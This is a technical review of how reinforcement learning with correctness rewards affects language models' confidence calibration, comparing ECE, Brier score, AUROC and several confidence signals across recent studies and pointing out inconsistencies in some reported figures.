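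After training on HotpotQA, average confidence rose by about 0.07 on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.16. On the unfamiliar sets, accuracy barely changed, so ECE rose by almost as much as confidence.

The improvement on HotpotQA was also the smallest possible. Confidence started at 0.93, so it could rise by at most 0.07, while accuracy rose by 0.23. If the model stayed overconfident, ECE therefore had to fall by at least 0.16, and it fell by exactly that much. The trained model was about as overconfident as its accuracy allowed, and histograms in the paper show nearly all of its stated confidences between 0.9 and 1.

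The HotpotQA test has 1,000 questions, so the trained model gave about 630 right answers and 370 wrong ones, with nearly the same confidence in all of them. A person who checked its least confident answers would find no more errors than by checking answers at random. But the starting model's AUROC of 0.54 was hardly better, so training could not have removed much useful information from the model's confidence.

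Results on single test sets separate the effects of accuracy and confidence on ECE more clearly. On GPQA, the model trained on HotpotQA had the same accuracy as the starting model, 39.5%, but its ECE rose from 0.51 to 0.60, so the whole rise came from confidence. On MATH-500, ECE rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but accuracy also fell from 46.8% to 38.6%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

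On CommonsenseQA the trained model had an ECE of 0.09. Damani and colleagues call this "deceptively strong calibration", because the model is nearly certain of everything and happens to get 91% of these questions right. The starting model's ECE of 0.00 on the same set is also partly luck. Its average confidence was between about 0.89 and 0.96 on HotpotQA and all six unfamiliar sets, although its accuracy ranged from 13.5% to 88.6%, so its ECE was lowest where the questions were easy enough for its accuracy to match its usual confidence.

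ECE makes calibration look even better in the mathematics run. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.05 as accuracy rose from 73.5% to 90.6%. An ECE of 0.05 would normally count as good, but AUROC fell from 0.52 to 0.47, so the model's confidence did not help identify the remaining errors.

On the unfamiliar sets in the last row, accuracy and ECE add up to more than 1, so their sum can't be the model's average confidence. The model must have been underconfident in at least one bin, which means it stated low confidence for some right answers.

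Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other starting models. ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct but rose from 0.34 to 0.36 for Qwen3-8B. The estimated average confidence rose by about 0.04 for both models. The difference in ECE came from accuracy, which rose from 16.4% to 61.7% for OLMo-2 but only from 61.1% to 62.7% for Qwen3-8B.

The paper's abstract concludes that "ordinary RL hurts calibration". For Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE and Brier results support this on unfamiliar questions but contradict it on questions like those in training. AUROC fell in all four rows, though by only 0.01 in the last. The body of the paper is more careful. It claims that calibration worsened relative to the starting model only on unfamiliar questions, and describes both models as poorly calibrated on the others.

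Even the result on unfamiliar questions is less certain than it looks, because Damani and colleagues asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. They told the starting model to give a confidence along with its answer. For the trained model, they appended a sentence after its answer, telling it that thinking time had ended and asking for a number from 0 to 100. They used that sentence on the starting model only when its response contained no readable confidence.

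Changing the prompt affected calibration about as much as the training did. When the researchers prompted the same HotpotQA-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on the unfamiliar sets was 0.39 instead of 0.46 and its Brier score was 0.41 instead of 0.46, both as good as the starting model's. The starting model did not get the longer prompt, which might have helped it too, so this doesn't prove that training was harmless. But the 0.06 rise in ECE after training is too small to attribute to the reward when a change of prompt can remove it.

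### Positive calibration error

Ma and colleagues recognise that ECE can fall trivially as accuracy improves. They therefore also report positive calibration error (PCE), which includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{m:\ \text{conf}(B_m) > \text{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

PCE separates overconfidence from underconfidence, but it still depends on accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, PCE equals ECE, so a gain in accuracy lowers both by the same amount. For a model that always states 100% confidence, PCE is the error rate.

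In their GRPO run with Qwen3-8B, average ECE on token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 over five mathematics test sets, while average PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The formula rules this out. PCE adds up some of the terms in ECE, and none of the terms is negative, so PCE can never be larger than ECE. After training it was larger on every test set:

| Test set | ECE after GRPO | PCE after GRPO | Error rate |
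|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.054 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.370 | 0.505 | 0.575 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.469 | 0.556 | 0.708 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.239 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.264 | 0.370 | 0.361 |

On MATH-500 and both AMC sets, PCE is also larger than the error rate. This is impossible too, because confidence can exceed a bin's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers in that bin. The five ECE values average 0.263, but the reported average is 0.248.

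The figures from before training don't fit the possibility that Ma and colleagues divided by the number of answers in overconfident bins instead of by all $N$ answers. Dividing that way would make PCE the average gap among those answers alone, which can exceed ECE. On AIME 2024, the starting model had an ECE of 0.461 and a PCE of 0.431, so its underconfident bins would need an average gap of more than 0.461. That is hard to believe of a model that was highly confident and got only 27.5% of its answers right.

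A copying error is another possibility. The paper's PCE values for token probabilities on the two AMC sets, 0.277 and 0.370, are identical to the ECE values it reports for verbalised confidence on those sets. The appendix describes how the researchers extracted confidence and calculated AUROC, but gives no other formula for PCE.

The reported ECE values are no more reliable after training than before it. The trained model's reported confidence on AIME 2024 implies an ECE of at least 0.555, but the reported ECE is 0.370. The rise in PCE therefore isn't enough to show that GRPO increased overconfidence, and the fall in ECE is too unreliable to show the opposite.

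The figures for verbalised confidence in the same run are more consistent. PCE was slightly larger than ECE on two test sets before training, but on none afterwards. Average PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363 and ECE from 0.435 to 0.372, while accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. By the identity above, average stated confidence rose by about 5 points, less than half the gain in accuracy. The model became less overconfident on average, but its stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

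Ma and colleagues also applied GRPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. ECE fell in nine of the ten comparisons with the starting models, usually by about as much as accuracy rose. But for Llama on AMC 2024, ECE fell from 0.670 to 0.492 while accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 11.5%, so average confidence almost certainly fell too. The paper doesn't report PCE or AUROC for these runs, and it doesn't specify the confidence signal.

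### Choosing a measure for a use

The right measure depends on how the confidence will be used. One common use is to send doubtful answers to a person. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, describes this use and reports a measure suited to it alongside ECE. The evaluator ranks answers by confidence, keeps the most confident fraction, and measures accuracy on those. Repeating this for every fraction from 0 to 1 gives a curve of accuracy against coverage, the fraction kept, and the area under the curve summarises it.

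If a hospital has staff to review the least confident 20% of answers, only the order of the confidences matters. AUROC and the coverage curve both evaluate that order. AUROC is easier to compare between models because a gain in accuracy doesn't automatically raise it, whereas the coverage curve shows how many errors remain. A fixed rule such as "act without review above 95% confidence" also requires the confidence values near 95% to be accurate.

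Choosing the best of several responses to one question requires the within-question version of AUROC that Wang, Lou and colleagues used.

ECE is relevant if a user will read the confidence as a probability, because its value then matters. But ECE is not enough on its own. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) points out that one can always achieve calibration by dividing cases into groups and giving each case its group's average outcome. The opening example did this with a single group, giving all ten answers 60% confidence.

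The Brier score rewards both accurate values and useful distinctions, and a standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, separates the two. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence,

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}_m - a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

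Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the credit for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. For those ten answers with their original confidences, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why it is useful to measure resolution separately from ECE. Verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.036, a signal based on consensus in the model's behaviour had 0.043, and a signal from inside the model had 0.037. These values are too close to tell apart statistically, but the consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of verbalised confidence. The figures for each signal pool different questions, so some of the difference could come from the questions.

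The decomposition describes Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run more clearly than ECE does. The trained model stated almost the same confidence for every answer, so its resolution was about zero. Its error rate was 0.37, so its reliability penalty was about 0.37² = 0.14 and its uncertainty was 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23, which add up to its Brier score of 0.37. The starting model's uncertainty was 0.24, which left about 0.29 for the other two terms combined. The reliability penalty roughly halved, and resolution was close to zero both before and after training.

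Even the reliability penalty depends partly on accuracy. For a model that always states 100% confidence, the penalty is the square of the error rate, so it shrinks as accuracy rises. No single measure is therefore enough to show whether training improved a model's confidence.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) already reported ECE, AUROC and the Brier score together, and found cases where the best AUROC did not coincide with the best calibration. For a study of reinforcement learning, the most useful addition would be average confidence. It is easy to calculate, and comparing it with accuracy shows whether ECE fell because the model became less confident or just because it got more answers right.

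A comparable study would report accuracy, average confidence, ECE, the Brier score, and AUROC (overall and within questions) for both the starting model and the trained model. Both models would need the same questions and the same request for confidence, and results on small test sets such as AIME would need error ranges. The researchers could also control for accuracy by repeating the comparison on questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Both models then have the same accuracy, so a difference in average confidence can't be offset by a gain in right answers. This comparison leaves out the questions that the model learned to solve during training, so it can only supplement the full results.

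## How the starting model and the confidence signal change the answer

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement confidence in pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. On competition mathematics, the pretrained Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.030 when it answered at once and 0.202 when it reasoned first. The post-trained version had an error of 0.154 when it reasoned first. Post-training therefore appears to improve calibration when both versions reason first, but to harm it when the comparison is with the pretrained version answering at once.

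The choice of confidence signal can change the conclusion in the same way. One signal may not change during training because it started close to 100%, while another signal from the same model still has room to rise.

### Why next-token training should calibrate agreement

Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If a response ended in a short mathematical answer, they extracted it and compared it directly. Otherwise, a second language model extracted the answer, and on factual questions it also judged whether two answers meant the same thing. The model's confidence was the share of responses in the largest group, and the outcome was 1 if that group's answer was correct. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth average.

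Nobody trains a pretrained model to make these shares match its accuracy. The paper's explanation starts from the quantity that pretraining minimises, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Let $q$ be the probability of the favourite answer after an adjustment that scales all its wordings up or down together. The part of the loss that depends on $q$ is

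$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This is 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.673 at $q = 0.6$, its lowest point. The overconfident model could therefore lower its loss just by becoming less confident on these questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

The rest of the argument is only partly proven. It relies on the assumption that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can already predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed.

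The theory covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which both minimise cross-entropy. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but doesn't rule it out. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model works through a problem step by step, because the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has finished the reasoning.

The researchers tested the second idea by training a small add-on to pretrained Qwen2.5 models to predict the model's own answers from the question alone. They tested five model sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three styles of answer on GSM8K. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well. Its predictions were worst for step-by-step answers and for full-sentence answers from the smallest model.

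Minimising cross-entropy doesn't always produce a well-calibrated model. Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers trained this way were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration between classifiers and language models to when training stops. Developers of language models usually stop before the loss on new text starts to rise, while developers of classifiers often train past that point to improve accuracy.

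### Pretrained and post-trained models under three answer styles

The main experiment covers more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and test set, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. The answer style, set by the prompt, was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The test sets were GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

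Nearly all the pretrained models, even those below 1 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The table shows the errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model | Version | Word or phrase | Sentence | Step by step |
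|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Pretrained | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-4B | Post-trained | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pretrained | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | Post-trained | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | Pretrained | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-14B | Post-trained | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors above 0.94 are suspicious because they require a model to give the same answer almost every time and be right on no more than about 6% of the problems. Formatting may be the cause. The researchers discarded short answers that ran past 15 characters before the first line break. Qwen3 models often open with a short tag marking the start of their reasoning, then a line break. Such a response would pass the filter, and the tag would count as the same wrong answer every time.

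The step-by-step column is more relevant to RLVR, since models trained that way normally reason before they answer. In that column, the post-trained models had lower error at all three sizes. The pretrained models' error was mostly underconfidence. On GSM8K, for example, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the responses. Training that makes right answers more frequent would correct this, so a rise in agreement isn't necessarily a problem. But agreement can rise too far, and on OpenMathInstruct-2 the post-trained models tended to be overconfident when they reasoned step by step.

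The paper's abstract states that "RL instruction-tuning systematically breaks this calibration", but its experiments don't establish this for RLVR. The paper doesn't record which of its instruction-tuned models were trained with verifiable rewards, and it pools their results. Qwen3's post-training mixed reinforcement learning with other methods, so the table above can't isolate the reward's effect either.

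The paper separates the stages of training most clearly for Mistral-7B, where it compares the pretrained model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because only DPO departs from cross-entropy. But DPO doesn't use an answer checker, so the result concerns preference training.

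The best-known before-and-after result also comes from preference training. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that pretrained models' next-token probabilities are typically calibrated and that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. The GPT-4 result suggests that post-training can harm calibration, but it doesn't test RLVR.

Finding that a model is well calibrated doesn't show how post-training affected its calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The comparison doesn't include an earlier version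 of either model.

Post-training can also change which confidence signal works best. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites Tian and colleagues for the finding that stated confidence can outperform token probabilities on instruction-tuned models. If a researcher used token probabilities for the pretrained model and stated confidence for the trained one, a difference in calibration could come from the change of signal as well as from the training.

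### Models that start near 100% confidence

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied post-trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model chose one option from a list, and its confidence was the probability of the single token naming that option, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

They trained each model on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and tested it on that set and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Separately, they trained each model on 500 examples from OpenAI Moderation, a set of messages to label as safe or unsafe, and tested it on the remaining examples and on XSTest, another set of prompts to label. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a plain correctness reward and no Kullback–Leibler penalty. The last column shows their modified version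 of GRPO, explained below. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test set | Size | Starting model | Supervised | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 | 73.7%, 0.160 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 | 79.2%, 0.129 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
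| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 78.8%, 0.190 | 79.2%, 0.046 | 86.2%, 0.115 | 88.3%, 0.053 |
| OpenBookQA | 4B | 88.4%, 0.107 | 89.8%, 0.048 | 92.8%, 0.067 | 93.7%, 0.019 |
| OpenBookQA | 8B | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 | 88.6%, 0.087 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4B | 74.1%, 0.243 | 87.5%, 0.053 | 89.0%, 0.110 | 89.6%, 0.071 |
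| OpenAI Moderation | 8B | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.9%, 0.230 | 76.0%, 0.119 | 79.8%, 0.202 | 80.0%, 0.155 |
| XSTest | 4B | 80.9%, 0.182 | 86.2%, 0.083 | 87.8%, 0.122 | 87.6%, 0.089 |
| XSTest | 8B | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |
| Average | | 80.1%, 0.182 | 83.2%, 0.063 | 86.0%, 0.133 | 86.3%, 0.085 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve comparisons, but not by making the models less confident. On average, accuracy rose by 5.9 points and ECE fell by 5.0. Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, gives an estimated average confidence of 98.3% before GRPO and 99.3% after it, and the estimate rose in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Yaldiz and colleagues reach the same conclusion from histograms, in which most confidences lie near 1 both before and after GRPO.

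Supervised fine-tuning brought ECE much lower, to an average of 0.063, with about half of GRPO's accuracy gain. The supervised models learned to output only the decision, while the GRPO models reasoned first, so what the paper presents as a contrast between two training methods is also a contrast between two answer styles. Nakkiran and colleagues found, using a different signal, that answer style alone can have a large effect on calibration. Supervised training on worked solutions would help separate the effect of the loss function from that of answer style. The accuracy figures for both methods may also be slightly high, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the test set.

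### Why the final token carries so little information

Yaldiz and colleagues asked whether GRPO could have found better-calibrated responses to reinforce. They drew 64 responses per question from each starting model and counted how many gave the decision token a probability above 0.99. The share ranged from 94.6% to 99.9% across models and datasets. They argue that if nearly every response gives the decision token a probability close to 1, GRPO has no calibrated response to reinforce.

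To explain the high probabilities, they took questions that a model had answered with confidence close to 1 and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same dataset that led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token therefore repeats a decision already present in the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an option, even when that reasoning belongs to another question.

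The swap is convincing evidence about the final token. The explanation for GRPO's failure is less complete, because a correctness reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a calibrated path would earn no extra reward even if one existed.

The model's uncertainty may also survive elsewhere. If $r$ is a chain of reasoning, the total probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

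The final-token signal uses $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of an answer given a single reasoning chain. Suppose 40 of 64 responses reach option B and the other 24 reach option C, each with a final-token probability of 0.99. Any single response then has a confidence of 0.99, although the agreement confidence for B is only 0.63. GRPO could change how many chains reach each option without changing the final-token probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues had the 64 samples needed to measure agreement but report only the final-token probabilities.

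They also did not test a well-calibrated starting model. They argue that it would become overconfident too, because the final token would still copy the reasoning, and because a decision token's probability, even if accurate at 0.7, would rise each time its response earned a reward. They add that modern instruction-tuned models are rarely well calibrated. The argument is plausible, but they leave the experiment to future work.

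### Training the final token separately

Their remedy, modified GRPO, applies the ordinary GRPO update to every token except the decision token, which gets a separate cross-entropy loss with a small weight. This loss pushes the decision's probability towards 1 if it is right, and pushes all $K$ options towards $1/K$ if it is wrong. They avoid pushing the chosen option below $1/K$ because the model might then output a different option from the one its reasoning supports.

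ECE was lower than with plain GRPO in all twelve comparisons, and average accuracy was about the same. The largest accuracy loss was 2.7 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. Supervised fine-tuning still had the lower ECE in nine of the twelve.

The remedy's target is itself somewhat overconfident. If decisions in a certain situation are right with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the model gives them a confidence of

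$$q = p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

With two options and a true chance of 0.7, the target confidence is 0.85. On OpenAI Moderation, where the models were right about 89% of the time, the formula gives an average confidence of about 94%, which is nearly 6 points too high. The observed ECE was 0.071 to 0.087, so the target could account for most of the remaining error. A loss based on a proper scoring rule would not have this bias.

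Yaldiz and colleagues tested a simpler correction after training, isotonic regression, which uses labelled examples to map each confidence to an observed accuracy without reversing the order of any two confidences. On OpenAI Moderation, it cut the plain GRPO models' ECE to between 0.041 and 0.049, lower than with the remedy alone. On XSTest, it worked well only for the largest model (0.016) and left the other two with ECEs of 0.128 and 0.110. Applying it to the modified models gave ECEs of 0.028 to 0.038 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.035 to 0.072 on XSTest.

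These gains may not help a user who wants to find the errors. The paper reports no AUROC, and isotonic regression can't separate right answers from wrong ones if their original confidences were the same.

### Agreement before and after a correctness reward

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests agreement under RLVR. The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, without giving the models the articles that contain the facts. They then drew 16 responses to each of 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open.

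Their confidence score depends on how the answers are spread across all the meanings, not just on the largest group. If a share $p_m$ of the responses has meaning $m$, the confidence is

$$\hat{s} = \exp\Bigl(\sum_m p_m \ln p_m\Bigr)$$

Sixteen matching answers give a confidence of 1, and an even split between two answers gives 0.5. A 12 to 4 split gives 0.57, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues use the share of responses with the most common answer, which would be 0.75. The same responses can therefore look underconfident with one formula and overconfident with the other, so the two papers' ECE values aren't comparable.

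The table shows values before and after training with the plain correctness reward. The last two columns are averages over the three sets that weren't used in training.

| Starting model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 18.8% → 30.8% | 0.295 → 0.257 | 0.705 → 0.809 | 0.132 → 0.162 | 0.762 → 0.753 |
| Qwen | 23.6% → 25.5% | 0.305 → 0.301 | 0.841 → 0.837 | 0.244 → 0.243 | 0.770 → 0.764 |
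| Mistral | 24.6% → 30.7% | 0.256 → 0.253 | 0.775 → 0.794 | 0.182 → 0.190 | 0.733 → 0.732 |

In Yu and colleagues' runs, a correctness reward had a small effect on calibration, although their introduction says such a reward is known to worsen it. Averaged over all four datasets, ECE rose by 0.013 for Llama and 0.005 for Mistral and fell slightly for Qwen. Qwen is the weakest test of the three, because training raised its HotpotQA accuracy by only 2 points.

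Llama changed most, and its results resemble those of Damani and colleagues for verbalised confidence. ECE fell on the kind of question used in training and rose on the others. Average confidence, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, rose by about 8 points on HotpotQA, less than the 12-point gain in accuracy. On the other datasets it rose by about 3 points, with almost no gain in accuracy.

On HotpotQA, the AUROC of Llama's agreement rose from 0.705 to 0.809, making agreement a much better guide to which questions the model would get right. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA run, however, the AUROC of verbalised confidence fell slightly. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the confidence signal may not explain the whole difference.

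Yu and colleagues also computed confidence scores from the same responses in four other ways. Across the three models, average ECE and average AUROC each rose in eight of the twelve comparisons. The largest rise in ECE was 0.04, for Llama. The small average effect is therefore not limited to one formula, though all five scores depend on similarity between sampled answers.

All three starting models were instruction-tuned, and their ECE on HotpotQA was already above 0.25, so these runs can't show what RLVR would do to the well-calibrated agreement that Nakkiran and colleagues found in pretrained models.

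Agreement may be easier to change than the small effect suggests, because a plain correctness reward gives every wrong response 0, whether or not the wrong responses agree with one another. Yu and colleagues added a reward that favours agreement among right responses and disagreement among wrong ones, and average ECE fell from between 0.173 and 0.259 in the starting models to between 0.108 and 0.130.

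### The three signals compared

How far a confidence signal can rise depends on where it starts. The next table gives approximate average confidence in several runs with a plain correctness reward. Except in the first row, each average is estimated as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Signal | Run | Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
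| Token probability, whole response | Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Token probability, final decision | Yaldiz and colleagues, three Qwen3 models | Four sets | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Verbalised | Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | HotpotQA | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Verbalised | Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Five mathematics sets | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement | Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.56 |

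The final-decision probability was already close to its maximum, so its stability isn't evidence that the reward had no effect on confidence. The probability of the whole response started lower because it includes the reasoning tokens, where the model was less certain, and it rose by about 10 points. Both measure token-probability confidence, but a study that used only the final-decision probability would find almost no change.

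Verbalised confidence also started high, even in a pretrained model. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this signal, so a pretrained model can be well calibrated when measured by agreement and still state confidence of 90% or more for nearly everything. Verbalised confidence can rise or fall under a plain reward, and long reasoning can make it more accurate.

Agreement among sampled answers could change the most. A correctness reward changes it fairly directly, by making some final answers more common and others rarer. This can correct underconfidence in a model that gives the right answer too inconsistently, but it can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer.

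These comparisons come mostly from different models and test sets. Comparing several signals on the same trained model gives better evidence, and Ma and colleagues made the clearest comparison of this kind. In their mathematics run, verbalised confidence lost more of its ability to rank answers than token probabilities did, but they didn't measure agreement.

Other papers compare overlapping signals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that CalibSFT, its supervised calibration stage, improves two signals besides the written number. AUROC on familiar questions rose from 0.836 to 0.877 for a score based on digit probabilities, and ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097 for a score averaged over agreeing responses. But both scores are computed from the model's stated confidence, so they can't show whether agreement itself became better calibrated.

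Yu and colleagues examined a Llama model trained with Damani and colleagues' method, which adds a Brier score to the correctness reward so that the model learns to state its confidence accurately. Even so, the model often stated different confidences in responses that gave the same answer, and those confidences didn't follow how often it gave that answer.

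## Which cause explains the overconfidence

A 0/1 correctness reward gives a model no incentive to report its confidence accurately, but that alone doesn't explain why confidence would rise. The strongest explanation is that when a model can't tell some questions apart, it earns the most reward by always giving the answer that is right most often among them, even if that answer is often wrong. This can explain overconfidence in token probabilities and in agreement between samples. There is less evidence for the proposed causes of overconfidence in the confidence a model states as a number.

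### The incentive to guess

Damani and colleagues argue that a binary reward encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much reward as an answer the model knows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for a blank answer. They add that most benchmarks score answers the same way, so developers who tune models for high scores also favour guessing.

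They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

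The argument works for abstention, and Shi and colleagues' experiments with unanswerable problems support it. But the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the incentive to guess can't explain why that confidence would rise rather than fall.

One possible reason is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so tokens that express confidence are reinforced or discouraged according to whether the answer is correct. In the earlier group of eight responses, three of them correct, each correct response has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375, without the division by the standard deviation. Suppose two of the correct responses and two of the wrong ones state high confidence, and the other four low confidence. The advantages of the high-confidence responses add up to 2 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = +0.5, and those of the low-confidence responses to −0.5.

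Training would then make high confidence more common on this question, because confident answers were more often correct. If confidence were unrelated to correctness within the group, both totals would be zero on average. Ma and colleagues' claim that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration rests on the same relationship.

This spillover follows from how GRPO assigns credit. It can't have directly affected stated confidence numbers in Ma and colleagues' plain GRPO run, because the training prompts didn't ask for any, but it could still have affected hedging phrases in the model's reasoning.

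### Probability concentrated on a few responses

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that overconfidence is built into correctness rewards. For a question $x$ with a set of correct responses $\mathcal{Y}^+$, training maximises the total probability of that set:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x)$$

They claim that, unless an added entropy term prevents it, every optimal solution gives a single correct response a probability of 1.

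As stated, the claim is false. Suppose a model can solve an equation correctly by factorising or by using the quadratic formula. It earns the maximum reward whether it always factorises or uses each method half the time. Ma and colleagues show in their appendix that any mixture of correct responses is optimal. They then restrict their conclusion to optimal solutions at extreme points, which are by definition the distributions that put all the probability on one response, but the reward doesn't favour these solutions over the mixtures.

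Full confidence would also be justified at any of these optima, since the model would always answer the training question correctly. Ma and colleagues explain overconfidence by arguing that near-certainty carries over to similar questions, because a model's outputs change continuously with its input while correctness can change abruptly. This is possible, but they don't test it, and a continuous function can still change fast enough for confidence to drop on a similar question.

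Their trained model is also far from the state the proposition describes. If its typical response has 500 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.98, the whole response has a probability of $0.98^{500}$, or about 0.00004.

Whether a model keeps a variety of correct responses depends partly on the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Mroueh derived the ideal result of each GRPO step with the penalty, for a simplified version without clipping:

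$$\pi_n(o \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w(o)}{\beta}\right)$$

The weight $w(o)$ has one value for all correct responses to a question and another for all wrong ones, so the ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives two correct responses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and wrong ones the remaining 0.7. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the update makes the model correct almost every time, but the two correct responses end up at about 0.67 and 0.33, still in a ratio of two to one.

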